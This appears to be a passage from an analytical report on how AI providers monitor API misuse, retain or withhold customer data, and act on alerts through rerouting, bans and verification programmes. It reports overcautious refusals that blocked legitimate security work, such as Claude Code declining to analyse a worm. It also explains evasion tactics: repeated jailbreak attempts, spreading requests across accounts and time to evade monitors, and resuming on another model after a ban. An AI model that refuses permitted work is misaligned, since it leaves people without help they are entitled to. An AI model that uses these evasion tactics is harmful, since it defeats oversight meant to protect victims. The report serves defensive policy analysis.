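Such changes often have innocent causes. A company may hire a contractor abroad, move to a new cloud service or give its staff a coding agent. The provider can ask the customer whether the requests are theirs, and the customer, unlike the holder of a fraudulent account, has every reason to tell the truth. The provider can also disable the key at once, but any product that depends on it then stops working until the customer installs a new one, so a false alert would cause a needless outage.

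### Countermeasures and their cost to lawful users

Anthropic tries to attribute a group of reseller accounts to an organisation before banning them, because a network can quickly replace accounts that it loses one at a time. Even a mass ban may not be enough, as Alibaba's move to a second pool illustrates. Waiting also lets the operation continue while investigators map it, and the owners of stolen cards and keys may keep paying for it. A mass ban makes any false link more damaging, because a lawful customer can lose access over other people's conduct. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers could also find that a service stopped working properly without knowing that it had depended on Claude.

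Identity checks put the burden on individuals. In February Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters exploited most often, so genuine students, researchers and founders must prove more to get access. Anthropic can also require existing users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. Travellers and people using privacy services could trigger such a check by mistake. People who can't verify themselves, or who have good reasons to stay anonymous, lose the service even if they have done no harm. The checks also don't stop a thief who already has a verified customer's key.

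The American agencies also recommend stronger identity checks and closer monitoring of individual subscriptions. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists their indicators, including round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and sudden changes in identifying metadata. The first two also fit a legitimate programmer who buys a plan and leaves an agent running overnight, so they are more useful as a reason to look for links to other accounts than as grounds for a ban.

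Companies can find a distributed operation sooner by sharing information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google exchange information about distillation attempts, according to Eastland, and Anthropic also gives technical indicators to cloud providers and authorities. In an April memo, the White House promised that the government would share information too, ASIS International reported. The NSA, CISA and the FBI want model companies, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare activity, because the campaigns deliberately spread requests among them. But if one company mistakenly puts a lawful customer's network address on a shared list, that customer could lose access to several services and have no obvious way to find out which company listed it. Sharing also sends information about customers to organisations they never dealt with.

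For lawful users, the agencies' most troubling proposal is to secretly give suspected distillers worse answers. According to Help Net Security, providers could limit the depth of a model's reasoning, vary its responses or route a suspect to a less capable model without notice. This makes the collected data less useful and avoids alerting the operator, who might otherwise switch to another pool. But a customer the provider wrongly suspects would pay for a worse service and might rely on its answers, without knowing, as a banned customer would, that there was something to appeal.

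Anthropic has also made some changes that don't depend on whether it suspects an account. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning, which makes transcripts less useful for training but also gives honest users less detail about how it reached an answer. With Fable 5.1, new API accounts can no longer change the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. Attackers make such edits to expose the reasoning, but developers also edit long histories for ordinary reasons, such as removing material an agent no longer needs.

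## Keeping customer data long enough to see a pattern

A monitor can compare requests from different days only if someone has kept them. But many banks, hospitals and law firms buy access to a model on the condition that the provider keeps nothing. In 2026 Anthropic first required a stored record of requests to its most capable models. It then moved, as OpenAI did, towards a system in which the customer can hold the record while the provider's software searches it for misuse.

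### What providers normally keep

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs from its API for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Approved customers can choose zero data retention (ZDR), which keeps prompts and responses out of the logs. A milder option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also keeps them out but lets the customer use features that store conversations.

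Under zero data retention (ZDR), the model still processes every prompt and classifiers check it at the same time, but the provider then discards the text. If the thirtieth request in a series makes the first one look suspicious, nobody at the provider can go back and read the first.

OpenAI's version of ZDR has several exceptions. The company keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. It may also hold intermediate calculations from a prompt for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model, to avoid repeating work. Some features, including the Agents API, file storage and batch jobs, store data even for customers with ZDR. After written notice, OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a customer for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep whatever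 its classifiers flag and have people read it.

Anthropic also offered zero data retention (ZDR) to eligible organisations, but not to individuals. It keeps conversations on its Free, Pro and Max plans. OpenAI's ZDR also excludes personal ChatGPT plans.

### The 30-day rule and the reaction to it

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of customer data for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on every platform that offered them. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) could keep it for older models. The two new models share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and only approved partners can use it.

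Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two main reasons for the rule. Some attackers try to defeat a model's safeguards by sending hundreds of slightly different versions of one prompt, hoping that one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also be visible only across many requests. Anthropic later added that criminals had stolen the login details of some business customers, a kind of theft that is hard to notice without watching for abnormal traffic.

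Under the rule, no Anthropic employee could read the data by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system had flagged it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless a system had flagged it or the law required Anthropic to keep it.

Many customers still objected. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models, and that financial, healthcare and legal firms could not adopt them. On Amazon Bedrock, the first version of the rule lasted three days. InfoQ (2026) reported that AWS withdrew both models on 12 June at Anthropic's request because of a US export-control directive, and customers who had already turned on data sharing had to decide whether to turn it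 off.

In an August risk report, Anthropic said its data retention rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but was essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. Axios quotes the report in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

The following week, on 19 August, OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing, which it said would let it keep offering ZDR. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, illustrated for reporters a risk that appears only over time with the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. The preview contained few technical details. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that it did not explain how the system would handle false positives.

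On 1 September, alongside Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company designed it with more than 100 businesses, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR. AWS says this exemption runs until 31 December 2026 on Bedrock. Anthropic has therefore allowed some of its largest customers to use its most capable generally available model for several months without keeping the record it called essential in August.

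### What the companies have released

Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November, after private tests with Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe. It works with Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own platform, and Anthropic plans to add Microsoft Foundry.

OpenAI had promised to start its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. It now offers Private Safety Processing in two forms, according to its documentation, which refers customers to the white paper for further terms. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that OpenAI is also running early tests of "private inference", which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while the model processes them.

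The latest change is that customers can run Claude inside their own data centres on AWS equipment, which Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced on 2 December. Any system that monitors this use across requests will have to run in those data centres or receive data from them.

### How Private Safety Processing works

The two forms of OpenAI's system keep content in different places. In the first, ZDR with Private Safety Processing, the customer sets up and controls the storage, and OpenAI's automated systems read related prompts and responses there to look for patterns.

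In the second, Private Retention, OpenAI stores the content on its own servers, encrypted so that only someone with the right key can read it. In August OpenAI said that the customer would control the keys and that its own staff would have no copy. The current documentation excludes the content from human review "unless required by applicable law", so someone may be able to decrypt it in some circumstances, perhaps with the customer's help. OpenAI can also require a customer to accept Private Retention instead of ZDR for certain models if it gives written notice.

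When the software detects a risk in either form, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer receives the full alert and investigates it using its own records. It can send OpenAI the relevant content to appeal or to explain that the work was legitimate.

Private Retention may not preserve a complete history, because OpenAI's documentation provides for keeping only flagged content and a sample of other requests. This makes it weak against an attack made up of harmless-looking requests, few of which would be flagged. In the earlier example, 30 requests raised the odds of misuse to 19 to 1. If OpenAI sampled one request in ten (an invented figure), it would keep about three of the 30, and the odds would be only about 1 to 3,000.

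### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic's system keeps the 30-day requirement but moves the data to the customer's cloud account. It works as follows:

1. The customer sends a request, and Anthropic's usual classifiers check it in real time.
2. The system writes an encrypted record to the customer's storage and promptly deletes its temporary copy. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the record can include the model's reasoning as well as the prompt and response. The customer controls the keys, the access rules and the log of who has opened the data.
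3. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, makes what Metz describes as occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, for stolen credentials and for agents that exceed their instructions.
4. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer. This gives the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses.
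5. Anthropic also receives an alert and some metadata, without the content.
6. The customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, gives a deadline of seven days on Anthropic's own platform.

In September, Anthropic emphasised that flags would go directly to the customer. The beta gives Anthropic a larger role than that suggested, because Anthropic learns of each alert and expects an answer.

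According to Exame, the customer's staff cannot read the stored records directly. To review the conversations, they presumably need a separate tool or their own copies. This storage format may be meant to protect the model's reasoning from distillation.

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is stored | With the customer, or encrypted on OpenAI's servers | In the customer's cloud account |
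| Who controls the keys | The customer, according to the August preview | The customer |
| What reads the content | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's software, which Amazon and Google operate on their own platforms |
| What the provider learns | Type and severity of the suspected activity | That there is an alert, plus metadata |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer |
| How the customer responds | It can share content to explain or appeal | It reports the result of its review |

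Both systems leave out some of the services most useful for running agents. Anthropic's beta does not cover session data from Claude Managed Agents, uploaded files, batch results or the containers where Claude runs code. OpenAI's Agents API is not eligible for ZDR or Private Retention. A business that must not leave data with the provider therefore can't use these services for sensitive work.

The two companies also differ on health data. Anthropic's beta excludes workspaces set up for HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy. OpenAI allows patient data under Private Retention if the customer has signed its healthcare agreement and uses eligible features.

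### Trusting software that reads everything

Customer-held keys protect the stored text from the provider's employees, but the monitoring software has to decrypt the text to search it. The customer has to trust that the software reports only what the provider has promised, and that the next version will too. Even a short alert can be sensitive. If a drug company's account triggered a warning about biological weapons, the provider would learn something about the company's research without reading the stored text.

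Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks verification is the hard part. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he says that OpenAI's design is entirely feasible, since security companies have worked with derived signals for a generation. But he points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. Customers need to know what it retains as well as whether it stores their prompts.

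Confidential computing could provide some of the missing proof. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes isolated areas inside a computer that keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only for a calculation. This is meant to protect the data even if an intruder controls the operating system. Remote attestation, a related technique, lets an outsider check which program is running in the isolated area. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues that such tools give stronger guarantees than a written policy and can reduce routine human access without weakening safeguards.

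Tetali also lists difficulties, including software updates, incidents and appeals. Updates are difficult because attestation can confirm which version of a program is running, but the customer still has to find out what that version does. Providers revise their detection methods often, and publishing every detail would help attackers avoid them. Independent auditors could inspect the code privately, though customers would then have to trust the auditors.

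A recent case shows why customers might want more than a promise. Abdullahi reports that OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models, removed 125 endpoints from its zero data retention (ZDR) list and dropped three AI providers after researchers found that some prompts were exposed or passed through undisclosed third parties.

### What the provider's investigators lose

With only an alert and metadata, Anthropic's investigators could not have established the scale of the GTG-1002 campaign. They would have needed the customer to tell them which systems the attackers had targeted and what they had stolen.

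The loss is smaller than this comparison suggests, because GTG-1002 used multiple accounts it had opened itself, and neither company offers ZDR to everyone who signs up. The new systems cover established businesses, where the most likely threats are a thief with a stolen key, a dishonest employee, a user of a product the business has built on the model, or an agent that has gone beyond its instructions.

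The customer can investigate some of these threats better than the provider can. If an alert reports a possible break-in, a bank can check whether it hired someone to test that system, which is often the fact the provider lacks. The bank also has a strong motive to find a thief who is using its key. It has less motive to trace the other organisations the thief attacked, especially if admitting the theft could expose it to lawsuits. And a security team may find it hard to report misconduct by its own managers.

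Gogia says that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* makes the same point about staffing the alert queue. The large banks that helped design Anthropic's system already have people who do this work. A small company with the same confidentiality duties may have nobody free to do it, particularly if most alerts are false.

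Delay is also a problem. Abdullahi gives seven days for a customer's reply, and in that time an agent that sends two requests a second makes about 1.2 million, unless someone cuts it off sooner. Occasional scans also find a pattern only after the model has answered, whereas the experimental monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built could refuse the request that completed the pattern.

The 30-day window limits detection too, even when the provider holds the data. The confirmed part of the GTG-1002 campaign fits within that window, but the group that attacked Vietnamese infrastructure used Claude for nine months. If an operator spread the 30 requests in the earlier example evenly over 60 days, a monitor would have only 15 to analyze at a time, and the odds of misuse would reach only about 1 to 23.

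Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also promised not to train classifiers on the customer's stored data. This protects the customer, but Anthropic cannot directly use an attack the software missed to improve the next version. It will depend more on tests, its other traffic and what customers choose to tell it.

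### Patterns across several customers

A provider can detect some operations only by comparing different customers' accounts. Repeated prompts, for example, helped Anthropic link the accounts in the distillation campaigns. If each customer keeps its content under its own keys, the software needs permission to search several stores together. Otherwise it has to extract something from each store, such as a numerical summary of a prompt, and keep it elsewhere. A summary detailed enough to match similar prompts may also reveal what they were about, which would weaken the privacy the system is meant to provide.

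The cloud platforms divide the record further, since data from Bedrock and from the version of Claude that Google manages stays within the cloud company's environment. If an operator used keys stolen from three businesses, one on Bedrock, one on Google's platform and one on Anthropic's own, the records of the operation would be split across three separate systems.

Alerts and metadata can still help. If five customers receive the same kind of warning on the same day, a provider might suspect a connection and ask them to look for a shared source. The provider would have no such clue if the activity at each customer was too slight to trigger an alert. An attacker who divides a task among many stolen accounts would benefit most from this gap.

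### The argument for keeping less

The privacy objection is partly legal. Anthropic's customers told it that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information and drug safety reports. A business that gives another company access to such data may have to notify all its customers and change their contracts. It also has to show auditors how the data is stored.

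Willing's further claim that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, is too strong as a general statement. The GDPR can allow a supplier to hold personal data for 30 days, but it requires a lawful basis and a suitable contract, and it forbids keeping the data longer than its purpose requires. A company could meet these conditions and still be bound by a promise to a client that no outside supplier would store the client's documents.

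Agents strengthen the objection because they send so much data. A coding agent resends its history with each request, and that history can include source code, internal messages and other people's personal details. A month of such requests from thousands of companies would be valuable to thieves and competitors, and governments and courts could demand it. The people whose details appear in it may never have used the model, and would have no way of knowing that its provider held them.

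A promise about employees' access does not remove the risk of surveillance. Software that searches every conversation for cyberattacks could search for other things if the provider, a government or the customer's management wanted it to. Storing conversations in the customer's account may reduce the provider's power while giving an employer a more convenient record of what its staff asked. Exame reports that staff cannot read Anthropic's records directly, which suggests some protection against this, although an employer may already log the same conversations in its own software.

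Anthropic responded to criticism of its June rule by saying that it had never trained on business data without explicit permission and had not introduced the rule to do so. But a law firm can object to storage whatever the data is for. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards meets more of that objection, but leaves Anthropic's investigators without the evidence the company had wanted them to have. OpenAI argues that its system lets customers meet their security obligations while automated checks continue. However, OpenAI has kept the right to replace ZDR with storage on its own servers, so a customer's protection could change with the next model it wants to use.

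Willing advises buyers to ask what happens to metadata and safety signals as well as prompts, and which countries' authorities can access the servers. Large companies can negotiate these terms. Someone who describes an illness to a chatbot on a personal plan may be sharing equally sensitive information, but they can't use either company's new system.

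## From an alert to a suspended account

An alert gives a provider a reason to look at an account, but rarely enough evidence to close it. Malicious accounts are so rare that even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent people. Someone still has to sort through the alerts, work out what each user was doing and choose a response.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful ones. It therefore flags 950 malicious accounts and 9,999 lawful ones, so fewer than 9% of the flagged accounts are malicious. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban more than ten lawful accounts for each malicious one.

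A second check on the flagged accounts can remove most of the false alerts. Suppose it confirms 90% of the malicious accounts and only 1% of the lawful ones, and its mistakes are independent of the detector's. That leaves 855 malicious accounts and about 100 lawful ones, so almost 90% of the remaining alerts are right, although the provider has now missed 145 malicious accounts in total. At half an hour per account, one person would need nearly three years to review all 10,949 alerts, but about 12 weeks to review the remaining 955.

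Real checks tend to make the same mistakes, because they often examine the same text and lack the same facts. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its systems, may set off a classifier, then a second model that reads the whole session, and then worry a human reviewer who has seen both warnings. None of them knows about the contract. Suppose that a third of the 9,999 false alarms come from people like this, and that the second check wrongly confirms 90% of them but still only 1% of the rest:

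| Accounts | Malicious | Lawful | Share that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 950 | 9,999 | 8.7% |
| Confirmed by an independent check | 855 | About 100 | 89.5% |
| Confirmed by a check that also mistakes testers for attackers | 855 | About 3,070 | 22% |

A second check is most useful when it draws on evidence the first check didn't use, such as the customer's identity or a reply from the company whose systems appear in the traffic.

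OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, reports how accurately its monitoring detects misuse. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether it is harmful or high-risk. On a deliberately hard test, the reasoning model caught 77.8% of the dangerous user prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were dangerous. It caught 88.8% of the coding model's dangerous answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were dangerous. OpenAI accepted these false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous cases. In ordinary traffic, the share of correct alerts could be higher because most cases are easier, or lower because misuse is rarer. OpenAI warns that the extra reviews create a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem, which can delay the discovery of real attackers.

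### Triage and investigation

When the reasoning model flags a Codex session, OpenAI runs further automated analysis, and people review only certain high-risk cases. It also counts strikes against each account, which can lead to a review by experts. The experts consider how much harm the account's activity could do and what the user seems to intend. If the user shows malicious intent or keeps moving towards harmful requests, OpenAI may act against work it would normally permit.

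Counting strikes matters because a determined attacker can eventually get past a check on single requests. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden cyber requests, given up to 200 attempts at each. An attacker who needs many attempts is likely to have many requests flagged, so a reviewer can still notice the account after one attempt succeeds.

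Investigators also have to rank cases with incomplete evidence. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the score zero. Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic adds the components of its risk score to avoid this. A user who builds working malware with obvious malicious intent still gets a meaningful score even when nobody has found a victim. So does an inexperienced user who accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. The disadvantage is that a high score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

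Anthropic found the 832 accounts in that study through automated safeguards and the work of its threat intelligence team. Its Safeguards team also includes specialists in policy, enforcement, data science and engineering. In a case like GTG-1002, the team has to establish who owns the systems in the tool results, whether a claim of authorisation is credible and which other accounts belong to the operation. When a confidentiality arrangement prevents the provider from seeing the content, the customer has to do much of this work.

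### What each response does to a running loop

A provider can respond to misuse without banning anyone, and the effect on an agent depends on how its harness handles the response.

| Response | What reaches the harness | Likely effect on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Block one request | An error or a refusal | The loop stops, or the harness tries another request |
| Use a weaker model | An ordinary reply, possibly with a notice | The loop continues with less ability |
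| Apply stricter refusals to a user | Refusals of more kinds of work | The loop continues with whatever the model still accepts |
| Pause access to a model | An error for every request to that model | The loop stops unless the operator switches models |
| Ban a user or organisation | Rejection of every request | All loops that depend on that access stop |

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that when an API request is blocked, the switch to a weaker model happens only if the customer has set it up. Otherwise, the blocked request returns the code that normally means success, along with a field that gives the reason the reply stopped. An unattended harness that doesn't check this field could mistake the block for a finished task, because a reply without a tool call usually ends the loop.

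An agent can also trigger a block when its user has asked for nothing suspicious. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. Because the harness resends the conversation history with each request, a suspicious passage in one file can set off the classifiers repeatedly. Anthropic warns that blocks can similarly recur when someone switches back to the stronger model while the blocked request is still in the conversation.

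In Anthropic's own apps, if a classifier flags a request to Claude Opus 5 for penetration testing or writing exploits, the conversation switches automatically by default to the older Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Opus 4.8's own safeguards may also block the request. Opus 4.8 handles the rest of the conversation unless the user changes back. If someone tries to extract Claude's internal reasoning, Anthropic blocks the request without offering a weaker model.

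Anthropic's billing rules also imply that these checks raise false alarms more often in cybersecurity than in some other areas. To discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, the company charges for some requests that it refuses before producing any output. It does this for biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models, where it says its false-positive rates are lowest, but not for the equivalent cybersecurity refusals.

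OpenAI made a similar switch in Codex but initially applied it to whole accounts. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company routed suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at hacking. Affected users could regain the stronger model by joining the company's trusted-access programme. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases, because the programme would not suit everyone. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), by April a monitor could reroute a single request, but repeated flags could still cause the whole account to be rerouted.

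Rerouting lets a lawful user keep working after a false alarm, though with worse results. It also lets a harmful agent loop continue, since an attack made of simple jobs may not need the strongest model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Users in ChatGPT and Codex can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

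A provider can also make the model more cautious with particular users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Flagged users can still use the model for ordinary work, but a security professional flagged by mistake could lose help with the tasks that matter most to their job.

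### Pausing access for one user or everyone

Under OpenAI's API rules for its most capable cyber models, the company may temporarily revoke a customer's access to the model when repeated suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, which OpenAI does not publish. Requests then fail with the error code cyber_policy. OpenAI refers to a seven-day period for these limits and tells customers who need access sooner to contact support. An appeal therefore helps a wrongly accused customer only if someone answers it within the week.

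For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI also restricts individual requests. A suspicious request may return the same error, sometimes partway through an answer. OpenAI doesn't give a reason for the extra check, but it makes sense because reviewers can't go back and read these customers' earlier prompts. The check may stop such a customer's agent at its first suspicious step, while another customer's agent might continue until the account reaches a threshold.

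After human review and warnings, OpenAI can pause one end user's access instead of the whole organisation's if the business attaches safety identifiers to its requests. The business still has to stop that user from signing up again under a new identifier, because OpenAI may have no other way to recognise them.

Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold because of unusual activity. According to Anthropic, members whose own accounts are in good standing see the restriction when they log in and can request a review. For API customers, Anthropic bases warnings on all violations across the account, so violations by one program can put a company's other programs at risk.

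### Telling victims and authorities

Victims may not know what happened even after a provider cuts off the attacker. Anthropic notified some of the organisations that GTG-1002 had attacked, and Guru and colleagues report that the company regularly shares its findings with government and industry. To warn a victim, investigators have to identify it from the traffic. A tool result may contain a company's name, or only a network address or an internal computer name that outsiders would not recognise.

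Warnings based on weak evidence can also do damage. If investigators mistake an authorised test for an intrusion, they may reveal a confidential project or send a security team looking for an attacker who does not exist. But waiting for certainty gives a real attacker more time inside the victim's network.

Much less is public about warnings to hacking victims than about reports of child abuse. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Its transparency page has no comparable figure for hacking victims, so outsiders cannot tell how often investigations lead to a warning.

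### Verifying security researchers

Security researchers often set off these detection systems. They may have to exploit a weakness to show that it is serious, and they have to study how malware steals data in order to understand it. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a case where Claude Code refused to analyse a worm that targeted Claude Code itself. The user had asked how the worm found and sent out access tokens, which a defender would need to know.

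OpenAI and Anthropic handle this by asking for evidence about the user in advance. GTG-1002's operators could just type that they worked for a security company, whereas in a verification programme the provider checks identity and credentials outside the conversation. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex and later reorganised it into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began with one level and has had three since October 2026.

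| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and checking patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing and exploit development, with specialised cyber models |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and confirming vulnerabilities |
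| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |

According to OpenAI, an individual who wants Daybreak Blue needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Approval takes effect only once the user or an administrator turns Daybreak on. Blue reduces refusals on several models, but users need Red to reduce them on Astra and both GPT-6.2 models. Members may not extend their access to outside customers.

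Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires more evidence at the higher tiers. A company's own red team, which tests its defences by attacking them, must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show evidence of expertise, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Work for clients needs separate approval. Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for Specialized Access.

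Members still face monitoring and some prohibitions. Every Anthropic tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data, though some organisations are exempt. OpenAI may remove members who frequently seek help with harmful actions. These rules matter because a provider that approves a customer knows who they are, but not whether every later target has agreed to be tested. OpenAI also concedes that an attacker might get through its vetting.

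An approved account is also especially valuable to a thief. Anthropic requires Defense Access members to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop allowing long-lived keys. This limits how long a thief can use a stolen key, though an automated attack can do a lot of damage in seven days.

The programmes favour people who can document their work. Independent researchers can't apply for the tiers that cover the most offensive testing, however skilled they are. Anthropic also considers a country's legal environment and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. A team responding to a break-in may not be able to wait for a decision.

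### False positives and complaints

Public complaints suggest that false alarms affect much more than professional hacking. Graham Helton, a security researcher, was asking Claude Code about new settings in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, when it blocked him. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) reproduces the message, which directed him to the verification programme. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that other researchers could no longer resume exploit-development sessions that had worked days earlier. Vaughan found dozens of reported false positives on Codex's public GitHub page.

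In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported high refusal rates for many defenders across leading models. The complaints come from people who chose to report a problem, so they can't show how often the systems make mistakes. Some blocks result from the safety margin Anthropic builds into its classifiers. After an Amazon report described a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier to stop it, although the technique had allowed only routine defensive work.

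Some users were also angry that nobody had told them about a restriction. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying customer who had already verified their identity describes noticing that Codex had slowed down and finding the older model's name in its logs. OpenAI was still adding notices to its products at the time. A person may notice such a change during a conversation, but the owner of an unattended agent might discover it only after hours of poor work.

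Verification did not always solve the problem. A customer of Cursor, a coding tool that offers Claude, reports in *Cyber blocks* that Anthropic told them to apply through Cursor, but Cursor had no way to apply. Cursor replied that it would offer the option to enterprise teams first. Anthropic now accepts applications through outside platforms that support its programme. In an email posted by Fintable (2026), Anthropic's staff told a customer how to report false positives that continue after approval. Some requests, such as those for help with ransomware, remain blocked for everyone.

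During the summer, OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after finding a technical error in its own verification process. It asked them to apply again but did not promise to restore their access. At that time, OpenAI did not allow retries or appeals after a failed verification, and its support staff could not explain or change the result. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

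Account bans can be more disruptive than blocked requests. In the Hacker News post *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme wrote that about 70 people at an agricultural technology company lost their Claude accounts at once, without warning, and were still waiting for an answer to their appeal more than a day later. The post shows how a ban can affect a business whose staff all depend on one provider, but it doesn't establish that this ban was a mistake, because alpinisme did not know the reason for it.

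Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) notes that customers depend on these safeguards but can't control their scope or sensitivity. It also predicts that security teams will share ways to bypass them. That would make lawful users look more like attackers and give investigators even more false alarms.

### Appeals and overturned bans

A banned Claude user can log in to reach an appeal form and can often export their data. Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than usual. OpenAI tells users to appeal a warning through the link in its email, or to contact support if they lost access without receiving a warning email. However, a user in *False Positive Account Deactivation* said the ban notice gave only a general help address, with no appeal link. The user believed that ordinary administrative commands had caused the ban.

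Anthropic publishes the number of bans and appeals every six months:

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. This could mean Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or banned a different mix of users. The figures cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they are weak evidence about cyber enforcement.

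About 0.4% of all bans in 2026 were overturned, but this figure does not measure the error rate because about 96% of banned users did not appeal. Many of them probably ran fraudulent accounts and had no case to make, while some lawful users may have given up or moved to another provider. Anthropic could better estimate the error rate by investigating a random sample of all bans, whether or not the users appealed.

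### What a ban cannot do

A ban stops an account from making further requests but does not undo what an agent has already done. Closing GTG-1002's accounts could not recover the data the group had stolen or remove any access it had given to other teams. Malicious software left on a victim's computer can also keep running without a model.

The operator may also return with a new account. OpenAI's list of remaining risks for GPT-5.3-Codex includes failures by its identity-verification supplier and failures to recognise banned users under new identities. Reseller networks keep replacement accounts ready for use after a ban. A physical security key makes an account harder to steal, but it does not prevent a banned user from finding someone else to apply for a new one.

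A ban may stop the agent loop only briefly, because the harness and its files can remain on the operator's computer. An operator who keeps records of the work, as GTG-1002 did, can connect the harness to another company's model, or to an open-weight model on their own hardware, and resume from the last completed step. The provider that imposed the ban sees only that the requests have stopped.

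## What the published cases show about how well detection works

The cases providers have published show that detection can stop serious attacks run by agents, though often only after the operators have stolen data. They don't show what share of such attacks providers catch, because a provider can describe only the cases it knows about, and it chooses which of those to publish.

### The 832 banned accounts

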